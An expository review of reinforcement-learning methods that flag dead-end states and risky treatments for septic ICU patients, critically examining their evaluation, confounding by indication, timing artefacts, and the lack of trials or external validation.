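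The table also shows that the change of scale only partly explains the difference between the methods. With α at 0.3, both should flag patients at a 15% risk, yet DistDeD flagged four times as many survivors as the original, so its estimates must have been much more pessimistic. The penalty is a likely cause, since it lowers the median in states where doctors rarely gave most of the treatments.

The comparison in hours is also a problem because the original flagged only 68 of the 167 non-survivors, so no lead can be measured for the other 99. The researchers also report results for 50 settings of α between 0 and 1, many of which flag a third or more of the survivors.

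### Telling non-survivors from survivors

A rule that flagged every patient on arrival would give the longest possible warning, but it would be useless because it would flag every survivor too. A fair comparison therefore has to count false alarms, which Killian and colleagues do with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For each of 100 thresholds between −1 and 0, they plotted the percentage of non-survivors flagged at any time in their stay against the percentage of survivors flagged. The area under this curve is the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen non-survivor as being in more danger than a randomly chosen survivor. An area of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

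A change of scale can't raise the area under the curve. If one method multiplies every risk by ten, a threshold of −0.5 on its scale picks out the same patients as −0.05 on the other, so the two curves are the same. Averaging over the worst tenth of outcomes could even lower the area a little, because it gives the same score to all patients whose risk is above 10%. So if DistDeD has a larger area, its networks must have ranked the patients better.

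Its area was larger by a wide margin. The researchers also tested each of the two new parts alone:

| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the average (original method) | 0.663 | 0.769 |
| Learning the spread (DistDeD's networks) | 0.774 | 0.791 |

The 20% increase in detection claimed in the abstract is a relative gain in the area under the curve, which rose 19%, from 0.663 to 0.791. It doesn't mean that DistDeD found 20% more dying patients.

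Either change alone gave most of the gain, and adding the other brought only 0.02 more. The penalty improved results even without learning spreads, which supports Fatemi and colleagues' expectation that methods designed for offline learning would improve on theirs. The gain from learning spreads is harder to explain, because the worst-case average adds no information when there are only two possible outcomes. Estimating a whole spread probably trains a network better. In the Atari research that Dabney and colleagues review, programs that learned the spread of returns played better than those that learned only the average, even though both chose their moves by the average.

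With only 167 deaths in the test group, each area has a standard error of about 0.02. The gap between the original and the other three is much larger than that, but the order among the three could easily change with different patients. The paper describes the figures for the spread-learning networks as averages over the settings of α in one place and as the best over those settings in another. If they are the best, the researchers chose α using the test patients, which favours DistDeD slightly.

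Some of DistDeD's gain over the original method may come from tuning. Killian and colleagues chose DistDeD's network size, learning rate and penalty weight after 100 rounds of automated search. They describe no such search for the original, which they ran with larger networks and a higher learning rate.

Their experiment with smaller training sets raises a similar doubt. They retrained both methods on random subsets of the 4,641 training patients:

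| Share of training patients | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.535 | 0.608 | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.663 |
| DistDeD | 0.685 | 0.706 | 0.699 | 0.702 | 0.791 |

DistDeD trained on a tenth of the patients, with only about 63 deaths, did better than the original method trained on all of them. Its area under the curve then barely changed until it had 75% of the data, and rose by 0.09 with the last quarter. Accuracy doesn't usually improve this way as data accumulate. The researchers may have tuned the settings to the full training set, or the results may vary a good deal between training runs. In either case, an area of about 0.70 may be closer to what DistDeD would achieve in a new hospital without retuning.

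Too much caution can make the method worse. When Killian and colleagues raised the penalty weight to 0.1, DistDeD beat the original only at some settings of α, and above 0.2 it did worse than the original at every setting. A heavy penalty makes the ratings depend more on how rarely doctors gave a treatment than on how its patients fared. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) describes a similar fault in programs that learn by exploring, where over-cautious estimates in rarely visited states make some safe states look like dead-ends.

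The ROC comparison is good evidence that DistDeD is better at predicting which patients will die. It doesn't measure how early the warning comes, because a flag in the last hour counts as much as one two days earlier. To show that DistDeD gives earlier warning, the researchers would have to choose thresholds at which both methods flag the same percentage of survivors, say 11%, and then compare how many hours before death each method flags the patients who die.

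### Outcomes between death and recovery

Killian and colleagues note that their method handles only a fixed list of treatments, a single illness, and a reward that comes at the end and takes one of two values. They do not claim that a flagged treatment caused harm.

The worst-case average serves no purpose here because of the limit on rewards. If the researchers had scored survival with permanent kidney failure as −0.4, between −1 for death and 0 for full recovery, it could separate treatments that have the same plain average. Suppose treatment A kills 5% of patients and the rest recover fully, while treatment B kills nobody but leaves 12.5% with kidney failure. Both average −0.05, but the worst tenth of outcomes averages −0.5 for A and −0.4 for B, so B is better by the worst-case average.

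*Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) tests this kind of goal on a simulated HIV patient, whose rewards accumulate throughout treatment. Programs that learned from fixed records and gave weight to the worst tenth of total returns had a higher average return and a higher worst-tenth average than programs that considered only the average. One program did worse than the others. Like DistDeD, it combined learned spreads with the conservative penalty, but it applied the worst-case average at every step instead of once to the total.

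Applying a worst-case rule at every step can greatly exaggerate risk. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of reaching a state with a 10% chance of death, and is otherwise safe. His true risk of death is 1%. If death scores −1 and survival 0, the worst tenth of his final outcomes average −0.1. A program that averages the worst tenth at each step gives the dangerous state a value of −1. That state makes up the whole worst tenth of his possible next states, so the program gives his present state −1 too, the same value as certain death. Killian and colleagues avoid this problem by training on the ordinary average and calculating the worst-case average only afterwards.

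### Continuous doses and irregular visits

Sorting doses into 25 combinations discards detail. Huang, Cao and Rahmani (2022) argue in *Reinforcement Learning For Sepsis Treatment* that such coarse categories cause problems in both learning and evaluating a policy, and they train a program to recommend doses on a continuous scale. The program is meant to find the best treatment and does not identify dead-ends.

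Extending dead-ends to continuous doses would require a new network and a choice of which range of doses to take the median over when flagging a state. If the range included doses far above any that doctors use, more than half of it might be lethal for almost any patient, in which case every state would be flagged. Limiting the range to doses that similar patients received would avoid this, but would require enough such patients in every state.

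Irregular timing is easier to handle, at least in theory. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (Fatemi, Wu and colleagues, 2022) studies patients who take warfarin, an anticoagulant, to prevent strokes. They visit the clinic at uneven intervals, and each time a doctor checks how quickly their blood clots and may change the dose. Most methods assume equal steps, but the researchers treat each prescription as an action that lasts until the next visit. If it lasts k days, they discount the value of the next state by γ^k. In a small simulated problem with uneven intervals, only the programs with this correction learned the best policy. The researchers report similar results on records from clinical trials of warfarin.

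With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, a visit 7 days away keeps 93% of its value and one 28 days away keeps 75%, so ignoring the interval distorts the comparison between them. Dead-end Discovery uses a discount factor of 1, so the same equation holds whether the next observation comes after an hour or a month. The risk of dying before the next visit still grows with the interval, so the only requirement for a D-value is that the state includes the time since the last observation or that the treatment is defined with its duration.

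The length of a step affects how well those values can be estimated from records. With hourly steps, a 72-hour stay has 72 steps instead of 18, so taking the maximum over 25 uncertain estimates can introduce overestimation four times as often. Deaths also make up a smaller share of the recorded steps. Killian and colleagues still add fatal steps to each training batch. If they used the same mix as in 2021, each death appeared in training about 11 times as often as it should have, compared with about five times in the original study. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) studies step length directly.

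The framework remains untested on illnesses other than sepsis. Killian's project page, *safety critical offline rl*, gives sepsis and diabetes as examples of where the framework applies, but both papers listed there studied patients with sepsis. Diabetes would be a hard test, because the harm from poor control builds up over years and most of it falls between death and recovery.

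## Can records tell a harmful treatment from one given to dying patients?

Dead-end Discovery and DistDeD both rate a treatment badly when similar patients who received it tended to die. A treatment can get that rating without harming anyone, because doctors give the strongest treatment to the patients who worry them most. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. The patient's condition is both the reason for the treatment (the indication) and the reason the patient may die, so the treatment looks harmful.

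### A useless treatment that looks fatal

Suppose 1,000 patients look identical in the data. At the bedside, doctors can see from signs the database leaves out, such as mottled skin, that 200 are severely ill. Of the severely ill, 60% will die, compared with 5% of the others. The treatment has no effect on anyone, but the doctors don't know that, and they give a high dose to 90% of the severely ill and 10% of the rest.

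| | High dose | Low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 180 patients, 108 deaths | 20 patients, 12 deaths |
| Less ill | 80 patients, 4 deaths | 720 patients, 36 deaths |
| All | 260 patients, 112 deaths (43%) | 740 patients, 48 deaths (6.5%) |

Within each row, the two doses have the same death rate. The program has access to only the bottom row, so it learns a D-value of −0.43 for the high dose and −0.065 for the low one. At the thresholds Fatemi and colleagues used, the high dose gets a red flag and the low dose gets none. Data from a million patients would produce the same error.

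A good drug could get a red flag too. Suppose the high dose cuts the death rate among the severely ill from 60% to 35%, which would make it one of the best treatments in intensive care. Then 67 of the 260 patients who receive it die, or 26%, and the dose still falls below the red threshold.

Hidden severity can make a harmless treatment look dangerous, but it can also make the patient's condition look much safer than it is. In this example, patients have a 16% risk of death whichever dose they get. But Q-learning passes the value of the best-looking treatment back to the previous step, and here that is the low dose, with an apparent risk of 6.5%. This may be one reason why the original method missed so many of the patients who died.

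### What a causal reading requires

The Bellman equation needs the chance of each next state if doctors gave treatment a to everyone in state s. The records supply that chance only for the patients whom doctors chose to treat that way. If u stands for the unrecorded part of a patient's condition, the two quantities are

$$\text{needed:}\ \sum_u P(u\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,u) \qquad \text{recorded:}\ \sum_u P(u\mid s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,a,u)$$

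The two sums differ only in their weights. In the example, 20% of all patients are severely ill, but the severely ill make up 69% of those on the high dose and 3% of those on the low dose. The sums are always equal if, among patients in the same state, doctors' choices don't depend on any unrecorded factor that also affects survival. This assumption has to hold at every step of the stay, and nobody can verify it from the records because it concerns unrecorded factors.

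The assumption that the records include everything that affects both treatment and survival is unlikely to hold exactly for sepsis. The 44 items that Fatemi and colleagues used don't cover illnesses that patients had before intensive care, which they suggest adding. A doctor who knows that a patient has heart failure may give less fluid, and heart failure also affects the patient's chance of survival. Killian and colleagues note that clinical decisions can also depend on a patient's lifestyle and insurance status.

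The other assumption is that doctors sometimes gave each treatment to patients in each state. Where they never gave a dose, the network's estimate is based on other kinds of patients. To show that one dose is more dangerous than another, a researcher needs enough patients on those two doses and on whatever care followed them. To show that a state is a dead-end, the researcher needs evidence on all 25 doses and every sequence of later doses. Records are therefore much better for comparing two common doses than for showing that no treatment would have worked.

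### Did the 2021 study rule this out?

Fatemi and colleagues anticipated the objection that the patients who died were simply sicker. They pointed out that survivors and non-survivors were similar before the first flag, that values dropped before it, and that the networks found safer treatments.

The 1,000 patients in the example look alike too, yet 200 of them are far more likely to die. The plots also compare the wrong groups, patients who lived and patients who died. Confounding by indication is a difference between treated and untreated patients in the same state.

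SOFA is also weaker evidence of how ill a patient is than it seems, because part of the score depends on treatment. A patient with low blood pressure gets at most two points for circulation without a vasopressor, and three or four with one. Two equally ill patients therefore get different scores if doctors start the drug earlier in one than in the other.

The timing of the drop doesn't show whether the treatment did harm either, because the doses rose at about the same time and four-hour windows can't show which came first. The last treatment is also one of the inputs to the patient's state. In the example, a high dose is a sign that the patient is probably one of the 200, so the network gives his next state a lower value. That prediction is sensible, but the value would drop even though the dose did nothing.

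In the example, the low dose appears to be a safer option that cuts the risk of death from 43% to 6.5%, but switching everyone to it would save nobody. Confounding by indication produces this kind of gap.

The flagged treatments may still have done harm, and too much fluid can certainly hurt a septic patient. But the study's evidence would look much the same whether the treatments did harm or were simply given to the sickest patients, so it can't show which happened. Fatemi and colleagues make a causal claim when they write that the flagged treatments reduced patients' chances of survival, yet near the end of the paper they describe the causal entanglement of outcomes and treatments as a subject for current and future work.

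Killian and colleagues make no causal claims, and they focus on flagging patients' states rather than treatments. But their changes to the method wouldn't remove the bias. The penalty for rare treatments doesn't help with a high dose that a quarter of the patients received. Averaging the worst outcomes makes the problem worse, because with α at 0.1 the high dose in the example scores −1 and the low dose −0.65, both below the threshold of −0.5.

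### Deaths that follow a decision to stop

Using death as the outcome is also a problem, because some patients in the 2021 data died after staff withdrew their care, sometimes at the patient's request. Many deaths in intensive care follow such a decision.

Suppose 100 similar patients are gravely ill. For 60 of them, the family and doctors agree to stop treatment, and all 60 die. Of the 40 who continue, 24 die, so the recorded death rate is 84%. The risk under full treatment is also 84% if all 60 would have died anyway, 60% if they had the same chances as those who continued, and 24% if they would all have lived. The last case is far-fetched, since families usually stop when the outlook is worst, but we can't tell from the records alone where the risk falls between 24% and 84%.

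The maximum in the Bellman equation doesn't correct for decisions to stop treatment. Stopping isn't one of the 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, so the program handles it as an event that happens to the patient, like a cardiac arrest, which no dose can prevent. If staff always stopped treatment for patients in some state, every dose in that state would have a D-value of exactly −1. The state would meet the formal definition of a dead-end even with unlimited data and perfect estimates, although nobody had tried to save those patients.

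The rules for selecting patients remove some deaths that followed a decision to limit or withdraw treatment. They exclude patients with shortened records who died within 90 days if staff had stopped a high dose of vasopressor by the last window while organ failure was still severe. They can't identify such decisions in patients who were never on a high dose, or in those whose breathing tube was removed. The 44 items don't include do-not-resuscitate orders, so the network can learn about these decisions only indirectly, from the kinds of patients who tend to have them.

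Withdrawal can also distort comparisons between doses. If staff turn off the vasopressor and the patient dies within hours, a dose of zero looks fatal. Confounding by indication has the opposite effect, making high doses look dangerous, and nobody has measured which bias is stronger among the sickest patients.

Maley, Wanis and colleagues (2020) discuss this problem in *BMJ Health & Care Informatics*. A model trained on past patients predicts the risk of death under the care those patients received, including decisions to end it. A family deciding whether to continue treatment needs to know the risk of death if it continues. Fatemi and colleagues cite this paper when they argue that ordinary supervised prediction lacks the formal properties of a D-value, but a D-value has the same weakness in how it handles withdrawn care.

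If a hospital used the flags, they could reinforce the bias. Suppose 100 patients get a red flag and 50 of them would die under full treatment. Because of the flag, the families of 20 patients decide to stop treatment, and these 20 have the same chances as the rest. They all die, along with 40 of the other 80. The death rate among flagged patients rises from 50% to 60%, so the flag looks more accurate, but only because ten people died who would have lived under full treatment. If the hospital then retrains the networks on its new records, they will rate such patients as closer to a dead-end.

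Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) studied this mechanism in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. They proved that a model can harm patients when doctors use it to choose treatment, yet still separate high-risk from low-risk patients well afterwards. A warning system that is accurate after its introduction is therefore not necessarily safe. Both dead-end papers warn against using flags alone to deny anyone treatment, but a flag could influence a family's decision even if nobody treats it as the deciding factor.

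Researchers could handle the problem more directly by treating the decision to stop treatment as a 26th action. The maximum over actions could then avoid it, and the D-value would estimate the lowest risk if care continued. Researchers would have to extract the time of each decision from the clinical notes, where phrases such as "comfort measures only" usually mark it. They would also have to assume that the recorded data explain why some families stopped treatment and others did not. Estimating the effects of doses requires the same assumption about unrecorded causes.

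### Which came first, the reading or the dose?

A causal estimate also needs events in the right order. The state has to describe the patient before the treatment it is paired with. Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo (2026), writing in *npj Digital Medicine*, examine what happens when it describes him afterwards, which they call temporal misalignment. (Parbhoo also co-wrote the DistDeD paper.)

Suppose a man's mean arterial pressure is 55 at noon, when doctors start norepinephrine, and then 70, 75 and 76 at the next three hourly readings. The average over the four readings is 69, above the target of 65. If the program pairs this average with the drug given in the same window, the doctors appear to have given a vasopressor to a man whose pressure was already adequate. If he later dies, he counts as a fairly well patient who died after receiving the drug. Averaging hides his low pressure at noon,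 which creates confounding even though a nurse recorded it.

The same mistake can hide real harm. If a litre of fluid lowers a patient's oxygen level within two hours, the averaged reading for that window already includes the drop. The program then treats the low oxygen as part of the patient's condition before the fluid was given, so it doesn't attribute the harm to the fluid.

Fatemi and colleagues build the state at time t from readings up to and including time t, and they do not mention shifting the readings relative to the doses. If they paired each window's averages with the same window's treatment, as their notation suggests, their study has the problem.

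The list of 44 items points to a more specific leak. The final version of the study dropped the three items that recorded doses directly, but it kept total urine and the cumulative fluid balance, which is all the fluid given minus all the urine passed. Adding the two gives the total fluid given up to the end of the window, and subtracting the previous window's total gives the current fluid dose. The network reads the record in order, so it has the data for this calculation. SOFA also reveals something about the current vasopressor dose, because its circulation score depends partly on that dose.

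If the state reveals the dose, then no patient in that state ever received a different one. The assumption that doctors tried every treatment in every state must then fail, and any estimate for other doses is extrapolation. In practice the network may keep only an approximate version of this information in its 64 numbers, but it has some reason to keep it, because it is trained to predict the next window's readings, including the fluid balance. Nobody has published a check of this. A simple test would be to train a small network to guess the current dose from the state, and see how much better it does when the state includes the current window's readings than when it stops at the window before.

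Overlap is probably less of a problem in the DistDeD study. Killian and colleagues describe the state as a history of observations before each time step, and they use one-hour windows, so any overlap lasts an hour at most.

One remedy, used in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, is to pair the readings from one window with the doses from the next. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, show that this creates another problem. In the man's case, it pairs the vasopressor with the readings from eight to noon, when his pressure was normal. His low pressure at noon falls in the same window as the drug, so the program counts his collapse as a result of the drug that rescued him.

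Frost and colleagues measured how often dividing records into time windows reverses the apparent order of events, using MIMIC-IV patients on insulin drips. They looked for cases in which a glucose reading prompted a change in the insulin rate. When both fell in the same window, their order appeared reversed in over 70% of the pairs. The proportion was high even with one-hour windows and rose with longer ones. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose, and windows often merged several separate decisions into one.

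They then used 30 virtual patients, in a diabetes simulator that US regulators accept in place of animal studies, to test the effect of regular time steps. They trained three offline learning programs on data with the natural, irregular timing and on copies with regular steps of ten minutes, two hours and four hours. Every program trained on four-hour steps did worse than the simulated clinician who had generated the data, and up to 60% worse than the same program trained on natural timing. Evaluations on the two-hour or four-hour data didn't reveal this, because they predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the programs achieved.

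Diabetes is a simpler problem than sepsis, and the simulator chose the time between decisions at random, whereas doctors return sooner to a patient who is getting worse. The programs also recommended doses rather than issuing warnings. The last result still matters for dead-ends, because Fatemi and colleagues tested their flags on patients kept out of training but divided those patients' records into the same four-hour windows. Their test therefore can't reveal errors caused by the windows.

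Dividing patient records into four-hour steps is a convention. Of 13 sepsis studies listed in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, ten used only four-hour steps, following the AI Clinician. That paper compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same patients. Steps of one and two hours gave the best and most stable results overall in one of its two set-ups, but the pattern differed in the other. The scores came from past records, so they don't show which step length brings a program closest to the true effects of treatment.

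### What randomised trials found

In a randomised trial, chance decides which treatment each patient gets, so severity doesn't affect the choice. If researchers randomised the 1,000 patients in the example, each dose would go to about 100 of the severely ill and 400 of the others, and about 16% of the patients on each dose would die.

The main trials of fluid in adults with sepsis have had similar results. CLOVERS (2023) enrolled 1,563 patients in the United States whose blood pressure stayed low after one to three litres of fluid. The restrictive group received little further fluid and earlier vasopressors, while the liberal group received more fluid before vasopressors. Over 24 hours the restrictive group received about 2.1 litres less. By day 90, 14.0% of the restrictive group had died before going home, compared with 14.9% of the liberal group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference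 ran from 4.4 percentage points in favour of restriction to 2.6 points against it.

CLASSIC (2022) studied sicker patients, all in intensive care with septic shock. The restrictive group received a median of 1.8 litres of fluid, compared with 3.8 litres under standard care, and about 42% died in both groups. ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2 (2025) tested adjusting treatment to each patient's circulation, which doctors judged by how fast colour returned to a fingertip after pressing it. Patients treated this way came off organ support sooner on average, but deaths within 28 days were almost the same as under usual care.

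These results weigh against the idea that doctors' ordinary fluid doses push large numbers of septic patients into dead-ends. If they did, giving two litres less should have saved lives in CLOVERS or CLASSIC. The trials are weaker evidence about unusual doses, so a flag on the top dose could still be right. Spread evenly over 24 hours, the difference in CLOVERS is about 350 millilitres every four hours, while the dose scale in the time-step study runs from nothing to more than two litres in four hours.

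A treatment whose average effect is zero can still help some patients and harm others. Extra fluid might save one in twenty patients with low blood volume and kill one in twenty with heart failure. The best argument for a method like Dead-end Discovery is that it might identify such patients, which trials of 1,500 people are too small to do for more than a few broad groups.

Randomised trials have also shown that giving fluid can kill patients. In FEAST (2011), more than 3,000 African children with severe fever and poor circulation received either rapid infusions of fluid or none. Within 48 hours, about 10.5% of the children given infusions had died, compared with 7.3% of the others. The Zambian trial that McMullan and Silversides describe also found more deaths among adults with septic shock who were treated under an aggressive protocol. In both trials, patients had little access to ventilators,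 so the harm may depend on how well a hospital can treat patients whose lungs fill with fluid.

For vasopressors, records are easier to compare with trials. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) applied reinforcement learning to the records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. The learned rule recommended vasopressin for more patients than doctors gave it to, and recommended starting it sooner, at lower norepinephrine doses and lower organ-failure scores. Patients whose treatment matched the rule were less likely to die.

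That last finding is open to the same doubt as the flags, but in the reverse direction. If doctors who start vasopressin late often do so because a patient has suddenly worsened, late treatment will look harmful. VASST (2008) compared adding vasopressin with adding more norepinephrine in 778 patients. It found that 35.4% died with vasopressin and 39.3% without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among patients with less severe shock, 26.5% died with vasopressin and 35.7% without, which fits the learned rule. But VANISH (2016), which gave vasopressin early to about 200 patients, found no such advantage, as 30.9% of them died, compared with 27.5% on norepinephrine. Kalimouttou and colleagues used data from far more hospitals than the dead-end studies did, but their rule still needs to be tested in a trial.

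### Separating harm from severity

Sensitivity analysis asks how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to explain a result away. VanderWeele and Ding (2017) proposed a simple version called the E-value. If patients on one treatment are RR times as likely to die as those on another, then

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

An unrecorded condition could account for the whole difference if it made death E times as likely and was also E times as common among patients on the suspect treatment. In the example, RR is 6.6 and E is about 13. Severe illness made death 12 times as likely and was about 26 times as common among patients on the high dose, which together are enough to account for the difference.

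Real differences between doses would be smaller, and a hidden condition could more easily account for them. If one treatment is at the red threshold, with a 25% risk of death, and another is at the yellow threshold, with 15%, RR is 1.67 and E is 2.7. A hidden condition that nearly tripled the risk of death, and was nearly three times as common among patients who got the first treatment, would be enough to produce the gap. Differences in severity that large are common in septic shock. Fatemi and colleagues could have reported E beside each flagged treatment, so that a doctor could judge whether the doctors who treated past patients were likely to have known about a difference between patients that large.

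The analysis is harder when treatment involves a series of decisions. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) showed that even a small hidden influence on every decision can heavily bias an estimate of how a policy would perform. Methods that make this estimate by reweighting past patients multiply together a weight for each decision, so an error of 10% at each of 18 decisions can make the weight for the whole stay wrong by a factor of 5.6. Useful limits on the error are still possible if the hidden influence affects only one decision. Analysing a single recorded decision, such as the fluid given in the first six hours, would therefore give firmer answers than analysing whole courses of treatment.

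Researchers could also look for hidden severity directly. MIMIC includes nursing notes, which neither dead-end study gave to its networks. Among patients whom the network places in nearly the same state, they could compare the notes written before a high dose with those written before a low one. If "mottled", "looks exhausted" or "family called in" appears much more often before the high dose, doctors were acting on something that the state leaves out. The comparison would show which D-values to distrust, though it wouldn't correct them.

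Researchers can also compare doctors with different habits. Two consultants who work alternating weeks may give similar patients very different amounts of fluid, and patients don't choose which week they fall ill. If more patients die in the weeks of the consultant who gives more fluid, the difference is unlikely to be due to how sick the patients were. The comparison assumes that the two consultants' care is otherwise alike, and it measures the effect only for patients whose dose depends on who is on duty.

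A simulator would be the easiest place to start. The transition probabilities in *ICU-Sepsis* are known, so researchers can calculate which states are dead-ends. They could add an illness severity that the records omit, let simulated doctors respond to it, and count how many harmless treatments Dead-end Discovery flags as the influence of severity grows. Neither dead-end paper includes such a test. In Life-Gate, the training data came from random moves or the program's own exploration, so no unrecorded condition influenced the choice of action.

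The most convincing test would apply the trained networks to patients from a randomised trial. Suppose the networks estimated that some participants in a trial like CLOVERS had a 30% risk of death with liberal fluid and a 20% risk with restricted fluid. The trial would have assigned them to one strategy or the other at random. If the D-values reflect harm, about 30% of the first group and 20% of the second should have died. If they reflect only severity, the two groups should have died at the same rate. A 90% chance of detecting the difference would require about 400 such patients on each strategy, together about half of everyone in CLOVERS. A smaller predicted gap would require combining several trials, and the networks would need retraining on whole strategies, since no trial has randomised four-hour doses.

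## Could clinicians act on the warnings, and has anyone tested them?

Clinicians could in principle act on dead-end warnings, but as of December 2026 no published test appears to have shown them any. All the evidence comes from the past records of one Boston hospital. From those records, researchers can tell which patients the program would have flagged, but not what staff would have done about it.

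### An alert and a list of doses to avoid

Fatemi and colleagues mainly aim to narrow a doctor's choice of treatments by warning against the riskiest ones. They also want to alert staff that a patient is getting worse when ordinary measurements may not have made it obvious.

An alert prompts a doctor or nurse to go to the bed and look again. It gives no diagnosis, so staff have to find the cause, which could be bleeding, a new infection or a blocked breathing tube. A wrong alert takes only a few minutes to check, but staff who get many of them learn to ignore alerts. Suppose a unit has 20 septic patients, all of whom will survive, and the software checks each of them every four hours. At the error rates in the 2021 study, a red flag on a patient's state would appear about once in four days, and a red or yellow flag about twice a day. A busy unit could probably handle that many false alerts.

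A warning against a dose is harder to follow, because the doctor has to give up a treatment she had reasons to choose. Suppose a man's mean arterial pressure is 55 mmHg, the target is 65 mmHg, and the software flags a high dose of norepinephrine. The doctor can give less of the drug, give more fluid or override the warning, but the software doesn't recommend any of these.

Timing is also a problem. The records give the dose over a whole four-hour window, so a working system would have to rate all 25 dose combinations at the start of a window, using readings from the previous one. If the 2021 networks were trained on readings and doses from the same window, their task at the bedside would differ from the one they were trained on.

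Marzyeh Ghassemi, the senior author, told MIT News that clinicians should keep making the decisions. She compared the program's 19,000 patients to one caregiver seeing the outcomes of more than 50 septic patients every day for a year. But the caregiver would also have seen the patients, while the networks had 44 numbers for each four-hour period.

### Early enough to help

A perfectly accurate dead-end warning would come too late to save the patient. A warning helps only while good care still could, and some patients flagged at that stage will live. Researchers can get earlier warnings by accepting a lower estimated risk as grounds for a flag, at the cost of flagging more survivors. The 2021 appendix shows the size of the trade for flags on patients' states (the counts are worked out from its percentages):

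| Hours before the end | Non-survivors: red only | Non-survivors: red or yellow | Survivors: red only | Survivors: red or yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 5 of 185 (2.7%) | 23 (12.4%) | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| 24 | 26 of 246 (10.6%) | 59 (24.0%) | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 60 of 273 (22.0%) | 108 (39.6%) | 0.3% | 1.8% |

With yellow flags included, the method catches about as many dying patients 24 hours before their records end as red flags alone catch at four hours. The looser threshold gives about 20 hours more warning but flags about five times as many survivors. At 48 hours, it would flag about 30 survivors along with the 23 non-survivors, if the two groups had records of similar length.

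Those 30 survivors were not necessarily flagged by mistake. If a patient's lowest achievable risk of death is 20%, four in five such patients should live. In a hospital that used the warnings, some flagged patients would also live because staff acted in time, and their records would look like those of patients who were never in danger. A helpful alarm system would then look inaccurate, the reverse of a self-fulfilling prophecy. The only way to tell the two kinds of survivor apart is to compare them with similar patients whose doctors saw no warnings.

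Killian and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to clinicians, who could make DistDeD more cautious in units where quick intervention matters most. This is sensible, but clinicians would need to know how many flagged patients staff could save with earlier notice, and nobody has measured that. An alert also helps little if staff have already noticed the problem. On average, doctors in the 2021 data had sharply increased treatment several hours before the first flag.

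### The same method in septic shock

Only one separate team seems to have published an application of Dead-end Discovery. In *Raising High Risk-aware in Hemodynamic Treatment with Reinforcement Learning for Septic Shock*, a short paper for the 2022 Computing in Cardiology conference, Yang, Li and colleagues applied the method to 7,792 patients from MIMIC-IV. These patients were much sicker than the 2021 group, and 24.7% died in hospital.

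The design follows the 2021 study closely. The team used 46 variables in four-hour steps, covering up to 72 hours around the start of shock, and condensed them into 64 numbers. Two networks estimated the D-values and R-values of 25 dose combinations. The team trained on 80% of the patients and tested on 1,169 survivors and 390 non-survivors. They flagged a treatment if its D-value was below −0.16 and its R-value was below 0.84.

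Those thresholds are almost the same as the yellow ones from 2021, so the two studies can be compared. The table gives the percentage of patients whose treatment was flagged, and the 2021 columns combine red and yellow flags.

| Hours before the end | Non-survivors, 2021 | Non-survivors, septic shock | Survivors, 2021 | Survivors, septic shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
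| 48 | 13.0% | 4.5% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| 24 | 22.8% | 8.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 12 | 27.9% | 13.6% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 8 | 32.0% | 19.5% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 36.2% | 29.7% | 2.2% | 2.1% |

The main pattern held, with few flags for survivors and a steady rise among patients who died. But the warnings came later. A day before the end, the method flagged about a third as many of the dying patients' treatments as in 2021.

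The figure at 24 hours is oddly low for such sick patients. A quarter of the whole group died, and the threshold was an estimated risk of only 16%, yet eleven in twelve of the patients who later died had no flag. For each of them, at least one network estimated a better than 84% chance of survival after the treatment given, assuming the best later care. Either better doses of fluid and vasopressor could have saved most of these patients, or the networks overestimated the chance of survival. The second explanation is more likely because the randomised trials found little difference between fluid strategies.

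Yang and colleagues chose their thresholds on the test patients, as the 2021 team apparently did, so the results probably look slightly better than they would on new patients. Yang and colleagues also included the fluid given in each window and the highest vasopressor dose among their variables, so the state contains information about the current treatment. The final version of the 2021 study partly removed this leak.

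They offer one patient's history as evidence that the method works. A doctor gave a high dose of vasopressor at the ninth step to stop the patient's blood pressure from collapsing. Heart rate, SOFA and other measurements then worsened quickly, and the risk estimate crossed the threshold. This could be confounding by indication again, since the patient might have deteriorated just as fast without the drug.

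A warning would be coarse because it would apply to a whole dose category. The top category for fluid starts at 664 millilitres in four hours, and half the doses in it are above 1,180. A doctor couldn't tell from a warning on this category whether 700 millilitres would be acceptable.

This study is evidence that a second team could make the method work, but it doesn't test the method at a second hospital. MIMIC-IV comes from the same Boston hospital as the 2021 data, and the two databases overlap from 2008 to 2012, so some patients may be in both studies.

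### Other hospitals and other doctors

Fatemi and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that they had not tried the method on another hospital's data or asked clinicians to judge its advice. That December they told MIT News that they hoped to use data from other hospitals. Killian and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they were working with clinicians to apply DistDeD to real healthcare problems, and that it was not yet validated well enough for immediate use. Neither group seems to have published results from these plans. There also appears to be no published clinician review of the flagged treatments, and no study that ran the software on patients during their hospital stay.

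The 2021 study of Dead-end Discovery relied on past records alone, as is typical of its field. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare from 2016 to 2026, including this one. Three had tested their programs prospectively on people, two had used a simulator, and the other 45 had used only past records.

Testing the method at another hospital would not be especially difficult. The 2021 team published its code and trained networks, and Kalimouttou and colleagues found records from 232 hospitals for their study of vasopressin. The result would be informative because the method could plausibly transfer well or fail.

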